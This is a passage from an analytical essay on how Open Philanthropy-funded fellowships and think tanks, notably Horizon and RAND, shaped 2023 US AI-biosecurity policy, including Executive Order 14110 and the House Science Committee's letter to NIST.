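According to tax filings later compiled by the website Grantable, Horizon received $30.1 million in recorded grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent, by far the largest share. Their share could be higher, because another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings need not identify. Horizon did have other backers, but Skaggs had reason to ask about its funding, and disclosure would have done Horizon little harm.

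Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides always supervised the fellow in his office. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's office said that the senator made his own decisions, but would not tell Bordelon whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with his licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

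Young's office gave the most informative reply. It said its fellow, the biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was spending more time on Young's role as a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. This is evidence against a coordinated team writing AI law, since one of the three fellows with Schumer's lieutenants was mostly doing other work. That work could still have been part of the AI-bio agenda, because some of the agenda concerned biotechnology and would have applied with or without chatbots.

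### The argument that catastrophe crowds out present harms

Deborah Raji, who had objected that the early studies' findings could be found with a web search, also criticized the network's preoccupation with speculative dangers. She told Bordelon it was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would turn its attention to AI only once, so it might act only on the issues it took up first.

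RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which has limited time for hearings and bills. Levine made the more relevant point that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, though that is little evidence of which grantees lawmakers were hearing from.

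The evidence that attention shifted is anecdotal and mixed. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico in November that very few people were asking him to regulate bias in facial recognition. Someone from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk, had just cornered him at a film screening to ask for limits on open-source AI, and he had been noncommittal. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but Alstott was a witness at a public hearing, not a fellow in anyone's office.

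Rounds is a better test of staff influence, because by December he had two AI staffers paid with outside money, one of them from Horizon. He told reporters that he was kept up at night by the thought of a biological war with new agents developed quickly using AI, a concern very close to the network's message. On the same occasion he said he was unwilling to put significant brakes on American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. If his staff had been steering him, they had persuaded him of the danger but not of the more restrictive remedies. He may also have reached both views without them.

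Some lawmakers resisted the emphasis on existential risk. Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, called such risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about them but was more struck by the immediacy of AI already in use, such as in sorting job applications. Politico noted that Foushee, Booker and Vice President Kamala Harris, who also pushed back, are all Black. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies technology, told Politico that this was no surprise because Black communities bear most of AI's near-term harms.

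Raji and Venkatasubramanian also argued that the network's preferred rules would entrench the leading companies, because only they could afford to comply with licensing. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Both arguments can be right, because a threshold protects small companies that stay below it but makes crossing it more expensive, which helps the companies already above it. How much it helps them depends on how high the threshold is and what a licence costs, and neither side gave figures.

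OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it, so it is difficult to say which policy a fellow should have pushed to please the industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, gave Politico a simpler explanation. He said many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many unwatched ones, and so are in no hurry to reduce concentration in the industry. If he is right, they might favour rules that suited the big companies without considering anyone's shares.

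### Other fellows on private money

Levine and Zwetsloot both defended Horizon by comparing it to TechCongress and AAAS. Venkatasubramanian had made a less flattering comparison, to former Google chief Eric Schmidt's Washington network, which he said used "the same playbook" of placing people with suitable funding. Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, was helping to pay for technology staff at the White House and in federal agencies.

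Seven weeks after his first article, Bordelon (2023) looked at the wider field in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. His findings about AAAS were in one respect worse than those about Horizon. The association has placed scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had dinner with the head of AAAS and proposed a special class of AI fellows for Congress. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, about funding it. Within weeks AAAS had added six fellows. Wagstaff reported interviewing on 15 August, receiving an offer on the 18th and flying to Washington on the 30th.

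| Programme | Who paid | Where the fellows went | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, later other donors too | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Refuses donors who seek specific policy outcomes |
| AAAS "rapid response" AI class | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, about 35%; foundations, nonprofits and individuals, the rest | Five senators' offices and the Senate Banking Committee | Companies had no say over who was chosen or where they went |
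| TechCongress | Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, at first; by 2023 foundations such as Knight and Ford | Congress | Takes no corporate money; avoids fellowships on a single technology |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook each "presented" a fellow | Two House members' offices | Companies said they had no say over selection or placement |

AAAS received money directly from companies that Congress was thinking of regulating. They paid about a third of the cost of fellows who advised senators on how to regulate them. Stretton applied the same rule as before, remarking that most people would object if large banks funded Banking Committee staff. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, said the Black Caucus fellowships were probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

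The comparison helps Horizon less than Levine and Zwetsloot hoped. It shows that the practice was ordinary, which weakens any suggestion of a unique plot but does not remove the conflict of interest. The programmes also overlapped. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 in leftover funds to help launch the AI class, and one of the class's six members came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Heinrich and Rounds each took fellows from both programmes.

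TechCongress came closest to meeting Stretton's standard. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on crypto or only on AI. In 2024 TechCongress nevertheless announced an AI Safety Fellowship in executive agencies with a $190,000 stipend, evidently because of strong demand for AI specialists. It promised to run the programme only once, and had an independent board choose the fellows from applications with the names removed.

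Congressional demand for fellows is the best argument for all these programmes. Open Philanthropy noted on its application page that 100 congressional offices had been interested in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019, and that each TechCongress fellow had received seven offers in 2020. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has been short of technical staff since. According to Moore, about two in three TechCongress fellows want to remain in Congress when their term ends, but fewer than one in three manage it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called fellowships essential but wished that Congress would pay for its own experts, and Zwetsloot said much the same. Large companies can also fill the gap through lobbying. By Lazzaro's count, five of them spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, compared with the $2.9 million that Open Philanthropy recorded for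 its entire first class of fellows. Fellows have closer access, though, because they work inside congressional offices, while lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

### Johns Hopkins and the pull towards catastrophe

Politico's December article has a different tone, with several paragraphs on how effective altruists in Washington lived, including a shared house in the northwest of the city, polyamory, and a source's recollection of white, male, marathon-running vegans. These details have no bearing on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and they made the article easier for its targets to dismiss. That was a pity, because the article also contained the first substantial public complaint from within the biosecurity field.

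Nancy Connell was the only biosecurity researcher to make this criticism under her own name. She had spent most of her career at Rutgers, and according to MIT's *Nancy Connell Session Overview* she was a senior scientist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security from 2018 to 2021. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Senior Scholar Nancy Connell appointed to NIH National Science Advisory Board* (2018) announced her four-year term on the federal board that advises on research with possible military uses. IAP's *Nancy Connell*, a profile by an international network of science academies, lists the intersection of AI and life science among her recent interests.

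Connell told Politico that her superiors at Johns Hopkins had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, and that they did so explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The Center's spokesperson replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant, in 2016, and was "not directed toward existential threats", and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to study existential risks. The spokesperson added that the Center had recently held a single meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund.

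Most of this reply addresses a claim that Connell had not made. Her word was "catastrophe", and a global catastrophe can be far less severe than an existential risk, which threatens to end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Open Philanthropy used the same word when it named "global catastrophic risks" among the purposes of its first large grant to the Center (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It did so again for the 2019 renewal, when Connell was at the Center, and for the grant that followed. Staff at the Center had reviewed the first two announcements before publication, so they already knew the wording.

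The grant records therefore support the general part of Connell's account. Open Philanthropy wanted the Center to do more on catastrophes and paid it to do so, so at least some people who worked there probably felt a change of emphasis. The records can't confirm the specific claim that managers told researchers to neglect other subjects or said outright that the next grant was the reason. Politico produced no internal document or second witness to support this claim, and the spokesperson's reply, as printed, did not directly deny it.

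Connell left in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so her story is about pandemics and is not evidence that anyone at Johns Hopkins exaggerated the danger from AI. All research funders also favor certain subjects, including the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon, whose grants had supported Connell's own laboratory for years. But a researcher who dislikes one agency's priorities can apply to another, and several of Politico's other sources seemed to feel that they no longer had that choice.

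### The researchers who would not give their names

One biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Another, who worked on both AI and biosecurity, said that constant repetition had led policymakers to take existential risk for granted: "We skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" The article also cited two biosecurity researchers who said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks. All asked for anonymity because they feared losing money or provoking funders linked to effective altruism. There may have been only two researchers or as many as four, because the article's descriptions of them could overlap.

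The researchers' fear of speaking out is believable. Open Philanthropy was a dominant private funder in a small field, and the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund a year earlier had removed another large source of money for the same work. When one donor funds much of a field, researchers can be afraid to criticize it even if they have never seen anyone punished. The one critic who gave her name had left the Center two years earlier and was near the end of her career, which is consistent with this fear. If the fear was widespread, biosecurity experts agreed less than they appeared to, because some of those who disagreed were keeping quiet.

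Because the researchers are anonymous, nobody outside Politico can check their claims, or tell whether they had studied AI, had been refused Open Philanthropy grants, or had rival projects to protect. The article also gives no example of a grantee who lost money for dissenting, and Open Philanthropy had paid for research that concluded AI mattered little to biological risk. The researchers' statements are good evidence that some people were afraid of the funder, but only weak evidence that it did anything to frighten them.

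The dissenting researchers had good reason to doubt that the models of 2023 offered a real advantage over the internet, since nobody had yet published a controlled test showing one. Their doubts about future models were a forecast, for which they had no more data than the people they were criticising.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that it was a mistake to treat his organisation's interest in catastrophes as "a dismissal of all other research". He said critics had derided its work on pandemics as speculative, but then COVID came and "we wished we had done more sooner". This is a good argument for preparing for pandemics but a weaker one for worrying about AI, since being early about one danger doesn't show that the next one is real. Berger also said that experts genuinely disagreed about AI and that he had "no desire to paper over it". In his published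 remarks, he did not address how he would protect researchers who disagreed in public, which those afraid to do so might have wanted to know.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, defended its sincerity. He told Politico that effective altruists truly believed what they said about AI and deserved credit for building a policy network nearly ten years before anyone else was interested. He said that those who accused them of distracting Congress from present harms were "full of it", and called these critics "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists" living on billions of dollars for diversity causes. Critics were making the same accusation against his own side, and his evidence was no better than theirs. His point about sincerity is more persuasive, and Connell agreed that these were people "who firmly believe that they're doing good".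 But it does not answer her complaint about Johns Hopkins, since a sincere donor can narrow a field as effectively as a cynical one.

The researcher who worked on both AI and biosecurity thought the movement's influence in Washington had a limit. Frightening stories would impress a policymaker for a meeting or two, the researcher said, but the subject would fade if nobody brought "something they can do about it". By the time Politico published the remark, RAND had already helped the White House write an executive order that listed actions to take.

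## RAND and the biological provisions of the 2023 executive order

Most of the biological provisions of Executive Order 14110 are in section 4. The full order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and also covers jobs, immigration, privacy and civil rights. Section 4 took up testing, reporting and synthesis screening from the AI-bio agenda. It ordered a study of open-weight models and did not take up licensing.

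### What the order required

The reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. The companies had to say who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights and the training process, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies also had to submit the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

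The 2023 executive order required a company to disclose the tests it had done, but did not clearly require it to do any. Section 4 also did not give the government power to stop a model's release.

To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security or public health. A model with safeguards still counted. The first example in the definition was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is close to a definition of uplift.

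Much of the rest required agencies to gather evidence, which was reasonable given how little was known about the risks in October 2023. NIST had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines and start developing ways to measure dangerous capabilities, particularly in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model could produce biological, chemical or nuclear threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone produce such weapons and to recommend to the president how to regulate the models concerned. The Department of Defense had to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks.

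The order was firmer on synthesis screening. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to draw up a framework encouraging makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security would then test how well the screening worked. A supplier that did not screen would lose customers with federal grants, but it could still sell to buyers with private money.

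The order cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks from open-weight models, including the removal of safeguards. It did not restrict the release of any model, but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations.

### The two computing thresholds

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10²³. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough guide to a model's likely size and capability.

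The biological threshold of 10²³ operations is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, so both times would be longer in practice, but the ratio would be the same.

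The general threshold was meant for future models. RAND's Jeff Alstott had told senators in September that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. The order does not explain why the biological threshold is so much lower. The most likely reason is that models of genes and proteins are much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold designed for chatbots would never apply to them, however dangerous they were.

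It is unclear whether the order's lower threshold for biological models would have applied to many of them. In *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the law firm Covington advised that the rules might not affect most AI systems, because a model had to both present a serious risk and meet the technical conditions, though Commerce could widen those conditions. If both tests applied, a specialised biological model could easily have been exempt, since it might not be trained on "broad data" or have tens of billions of parameters. But the interim rule refers to "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that such a model would have been covered.

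### Politico's account of RAND's part

In mid-December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the executive order, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in it. Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in his September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee released. According to Cruz's summary, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

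Politico had also obtained a recording of a RAND staff meeting, apparently the one at which Matheny said this. Bordelon told Schreckinger that employees at the meeting were worried about RAND's work on AI. Some feared that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way to put effective altruism's ideas into policy.

The employees had reason to worry about RAND's reputation. RAND runs four research centers for the federal government and needs officials of both parties to believe its advice is impartial. Alstott's written testimony to the Senate includes a footnote about RAND's "core values of quality and objectivity" and its rules against conflicts of interest.

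In its defence, RAND said that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described RAND's job as researching important subjects and sharing that research with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). According to Cruz, a spokesperson also said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz considered this an attempt to minimise RAND's role.

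The two main figures, Matheny and Alstott, had both worked in the White House until 2022, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the order later put in charge of synthesis screening. Alstott had earlier managed research for the intelligence agencies on AI and biosecurity, among other subjects. They would have known how such orders come about and whom to call. Bordelon told Schreckinger that moving from government to a think tank was not necessarily uncommon, but he was more concerned about Matheny and Alstott's links to a movement that was close to the leading AI companies.

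Politico's evidence is enough to establish that RAND helped write the order. It is less useful for judging how much RAND changed the order, because that depends on what officials already intended and how much they rewrote what RAND sent them. DailyAI wrote that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", which goes beyond what Politico found, at least as Cruz reported it.

### Alstott's licensing plan

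Alstott said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staffers in April 2023. That plan was much stricter than the order. An unsigned paper that seems to date from that spring, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, fits the description, but nothing in it identifies Alstott as its author.

The paper proposes requiring separate licences to gather more than about 1,000 advanced chips, to start a training run costing more than $10 million, and to release the finished model. The conditions for release would be stricter for publishing the model's weights than for letting people use it through a website. The paper starts with hardware because a government can count chips, whereas anyone can copy a finished model or post it anonymously, and by then it is too late to control.

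The paper also suggests that, without a new law, the government could use part of the Defense Production Act to make companies report their hardware and perhaps their training runs, which it calls a "novel, though credible" use of the act. Six months later, the order required companies to report both. For licensing, the paper suggests other measures, such as export controls and the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data, but section 4 of the order contains no licensing scheme based on either.

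The paper is poor evidence that RAND could get whatever it wanted from the White House. If Alstott wrote it, the White House adopted only the mildest part of his plan. If somebody else did, RAND was not the only source of the order's legal approach.

### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

Cruz wrote in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Alstott made them in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). The order and the testimony are both public, so anyone can check the claim.

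| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | A duty to report clusters; no security standard for them; planned checks on foreign customers of cloud companies only | Partial |
| Make developers protect models from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ operations | The same threshold, but only a duty to report what protections they had | Partial |
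| Require independent assessment of these models before training, during it and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | A duty to report red-team results; no independent assessment and no power to hold a model back | Partial |
| Create a "safe harbor" where companies and government can share safety problems | No such arrangement | Absent |
| Make providers of gene synthesis and synthesis machines check who their customers are | Customer screening, with federal research money as the incentive | Partial |
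| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, and support a universal screening system | Sequence screening with the same incentive; standard methods and tools; no minimum length | Partial |

Cruz's claim is mostly right about the subjects the order covers but wrong about the measures it adopts. Section 4 covers five of Alstott's six subjects but does not adopt any of his recommendations in full. Rating the third as "partial" is generous, because the order left out the independent assessment that was the point of the recommendation. Alstott had compared that assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. The last recommendation, on screening genetic material, is the closest match. In general, where Alstott wanted to require companies to act, the order required them to report what they were doing or asked an agency to study the matter.

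The strongest sign that Alstott's testimony and the order had a common origin is the figure of 10²⁶, which he gave the Senate 41 days before Biden signed the order. The figure could have come from either RAND or the White House. If RAND was already working on drafts in September, Alstott may have been recommending something he knew the White House was considering. The order also includes a separate threshold for biological models and a National Academies study, neither of which is in his testimony. These may have come from RAND's drafts or from someone else.

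Alstott told the senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics", including their design and implementation. He cited no study for this. RAND's own experiment, published four months later, found no average benefit from using a language model.

Alstott's statement could still be true in a narrow sense, because a model can assist someone who would have managed just as well without it. But he also said that more advanced AI would bring "ever-greater reductions" in the barriers to an attack, so his listeners would have assumed that current models had already lowered them. RAND's experiment did not show that they had. The order's wording was more cautious than that of Alstott, its best-known adviser. It said only that AI "could" substantially increase the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA, and it asked agencies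 to find out more.

### Other possible origins

Synthesis screening is the provision with the clearest origins outside RAND's drafts. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued voluntary screening guidance to makers of synthetic DNA in 2010, and the order directed officials to incorporate "existing United States Government guidance" into the new framework where appropriate. The order's main addition was to make screening a condition of federal research funding. RAND may have argued for that condition, but it did not have to persuade the government to support screening.

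The White House had its own reason to want the order's reporting rules. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased weights. The rules covered many of the same subjects and would have helped officials check whether the companies were keeping those promises.

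Other think tanks were making similar proposals. In July 2023, the Center for a New American Security advised the White House to set thresholds for "frontier models" and track the data centers capable of producing them (CNAS 2023). It also recommended minimum cybersecurity standards for those data centers and checks on customers who used large amounts of computing power. Alstott's first recommendation, which he made publicly two months later, was very similar. But he had been circulating his licensing plan since April, so CNAS may have taken the ideas from him, or both may have drawn on discussions among the same small group of specialists.

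Even licensing had support from companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for it soon after OpenAI's Sam Altman did. The White House left out licensing, although RAND and two of the industry's most powerful companies had supported it in some form.

White House staff are the hardest source to separate from RAND, because some of them had once been colleagues of their outside advisers on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help shape the administration's AI policy. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner's documents do not connect him with the biological provisions. Still, Matheny, Alstott or someone they had hired could have brought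 in an idea that seemed to come from inside the White House.

### Technical help or an "influence operation"

An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender for key provisions" of the order. If RAND had instead helped the administration draft and carry out "its own priorities", the researcher said, it would have been a "technical assistance operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative news site hostile to the order, later quoted these comments.

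This researcher distinguishes technical help from influence by asking who had the idea first. RAND is giving technical help if officials have already decided that companies should report large training runs and ask it what the threshold should be, but it is exercising influence if it persuades them that companies should report at all. In RAND's reply, its spokesperson had described its role as making initial recommendations, which Cruz thought understated RAND's part. The reply is awkward for RAND because, by the researcher's test, making the first recommendation is worse than writing the drafts.

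The distinction is useful but too strict. Think tanks exist to recommend things, and an administration that heard only from people who shared its existing priorities would make worse policy. "Influence operation" also normally refers to covert propaganda, but RAND had spent months making its case in public. In April, Matheny told a Senate subcommittee that the use of AI to develop new cyberweapons and bioweapons kept him up at night (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He also told the House Intelligence Committee, in a presentation that RAND published, that advances in synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security.

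The senators did not know that RAND was also drafting the order, or who was paying for its work on AI. Alstott's testimony described his career in government but did not mention Open Philanthropy or any work on the order. RAND promises to disclose who funds its published research, but his testimony carried a note that it was "not a research publication", so the omission may have complied with RAND's rules. A senator deciding how much weight to give his advice would probably still have wanted to know about both the funding and the work on the order.

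The senators also heard from a fairly narrow range of institutions that day. The U.S. Senate (2023) record lists three witnesses: Alstott, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET. Two of the three worked for organisations that had received large sums from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon complained to Schreckinger of an "echo chamber" in which think tanks across Washington all said the same thing about existential risk. One hearing is weak evidence for that, and witnesses with the same funder can disagree. But it does show how easily Congress could consult several experts and still hear mostly from organisations funded by one donor.

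Liberty Nation also reported that the order's reporting requirements closely resembled Open Philanthropy's priorities. That is unsurprising, since Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund Matheny, whose views on AI were already public. The researcher was right that RAND influenced the order, but nothing in Politico's reporting, as others relayed it, shows that RAND was acting on Open Philanthropy's instructions.

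### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

The more specific complaint concerned Matheny's position at Anthropic. The company announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust on 19 September 2023, the same day Alstott testified. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees can elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain major changes to the company or its business. The trust's legal purpose is to ensure that Anthropic balances its investors' interests against the public's.

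Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic, as RAND had pointed out. But he had a formal role in overseeing one of the few companies likely to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, while RAND was helping to write the rules for such models. People can have conflicting loyalties without having money at stake. The order also dealt with the company's main business, which made his position different from that of a trustee who works in an unrelated field.

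It is unclear how much power the seat carried. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a LessWrong post, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the details or said whether the trust had elected anyone. That makes it less likely that Matheny could have directed the company, but it does not remove the conflict, which depended on his obligations to Anthropic rather than his power over it.

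He left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in a comment under Stein-Perlman's post. The notice gives no day, so it is unclear whether he resigned before or after Politico's article appeared that month. The same reasoning would have applied in October, when RAND was helping with the order.

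In September 2024 Cruz wrote that Matheny "is" one of the five trustees, but Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz cited the original announcement, and Anthropic had been slow to publicise the change, though readers of LessWrong seem to have known about it by the end of May. Cruz could have made the stronger and accurate charge that Matheny was a trustee while RAND was working on the order.

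## The House Science Committee's challenge to AI safety research

Biden's executive order gave much of its testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small agency in the Commerce Department that specialises in measurement. On 1 November 2023, two days after he signed the order, the administration announced a new AI Safety Institute at NIST. The next day, NIST staff told aides on the House Science Committee, which oversees the agency, that NIST intended to pay two outside groups for research on AI safety.

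Six weeks later, committee leaders from both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to object to how NIST was awarding the money and to the quality of research in the field. They did not oppose the institute, and ten weeks after the letter, three of the six signatories asked Congress to give it another $10 million.

### The letter of 14 December 2023

The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the letter. The chairs and senior Democrats of two subcommittees also signed: Mike Collins and Haley Stevens for research and technology, and Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee for investigations and oversight. Foushee's office published the main passages in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

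The procedural complaint was that NIST had planned research awards without announcing a competition. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said that when NIST staff described the plan on 2 November, there was no sign of a competition, a public posting or a notice of funding. Lawmakers grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session about the institute on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. They sent the letter three days later.

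The lawmakers also criticized the research itself. They wrote that findings in the AI safety community were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from revision after expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. According to Politico, the lawmakers accused outside groups of hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to provide evidence. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that they worried about paying for evaluation methods that lacked validity. They asked NIST to hold grant recipients to the same standards as other federally funded scientists, and to brief the committee on how it would award and use the money.

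They also warned that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", and that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. The executive order had given NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write its red-teaming guidelines. An open competition for grants can take months, so the deadline may explain why NIST wanted to pick its partners early, but not why it didn't mention the plan at a public session on the institute.

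A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and that "no determinations have been made". The statement is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account unless NIST had changed its plans since 2 November, possibly because the committee was unhappy. It also implies that NIST had not yet set up a competition, as the committee had argued.

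Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming models. The request made NIST's work more open, but NIST may have planned it before the letter arrived, since the order already required it to write guidelines on the subject.

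### The unnamed recipients

The lawmakers did not say which groups NIST had in mind, and they did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy. In footnote 11, they cited the first report from RAND's red-team study as an example of work without academic peer review.

The claim that RAND was one of the two expected recipients comes from two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, who spoke to Politico. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. NIST would not say whether its staff had named RAND to the committee. The footnote makes the claim more plausible, but the policy professional worked in the industry whose models the institute was going to test and may have had reasons to want RAND kept out.

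The same sources said lawmakers and committee staff disliked the choice of RAND because of Open Philanthropy's money and RAND's growing interest in existential risk. If so, the signatories chose to leave this out of the letter. The policy professional also described the committee's concern as one of method, saying the committee was "truly dedicated to measurement science" and that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thought the letter showed that Congress was starting to realise "how much measurement matters".

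Other outlets soon conflated the letter with Politico's reporting. In February 2024, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the lawmakers had said they were "particularly concerned" about a partnership with RAND, though they had not said this in the letter. In March, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) described members of both parties as scrutinising the links between effective altruism, RAND and the institute. Nextgov, which quoted the letter at length, mentioned neither RAND nor effective altruism.

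If RAND was on NIST's list, the committee had good reason to want a competition. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had urged Congress to ensure NIST had the resources it needed, in testimony that the committee's Democrats posted online. Experts often recommend a bigger budget for an agency they later work with, and there is no evidence that Matheny was seeking a grant. But RAND had also helped to draft the order that gave NIST this work, so an award to RAND without a competition would have looked bad even if RAND was the best choice.

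### Was the criticism of the research fair?

The footnote about RAND was literally correct, but it would be wrong to infer from it that nobody had reviewed the report. Before RAND publishes a report, experts who did not work on the project read the draft. This is a real check, although RAND runs it and no outside editor can refuse to publish the result.

Most of the other research on AI and biological weapons had not been through academic peer review either. The two MIT papers and Sandbrink's more cautious paper were preprints, which researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. The most thorough critique of the MIT classroom exercise was a forum post. AI researchers generally rely on preprints because their field moves faster than journals do. If NIST had ignored everything without academic peer review, it would have had very little to draw on from either side.

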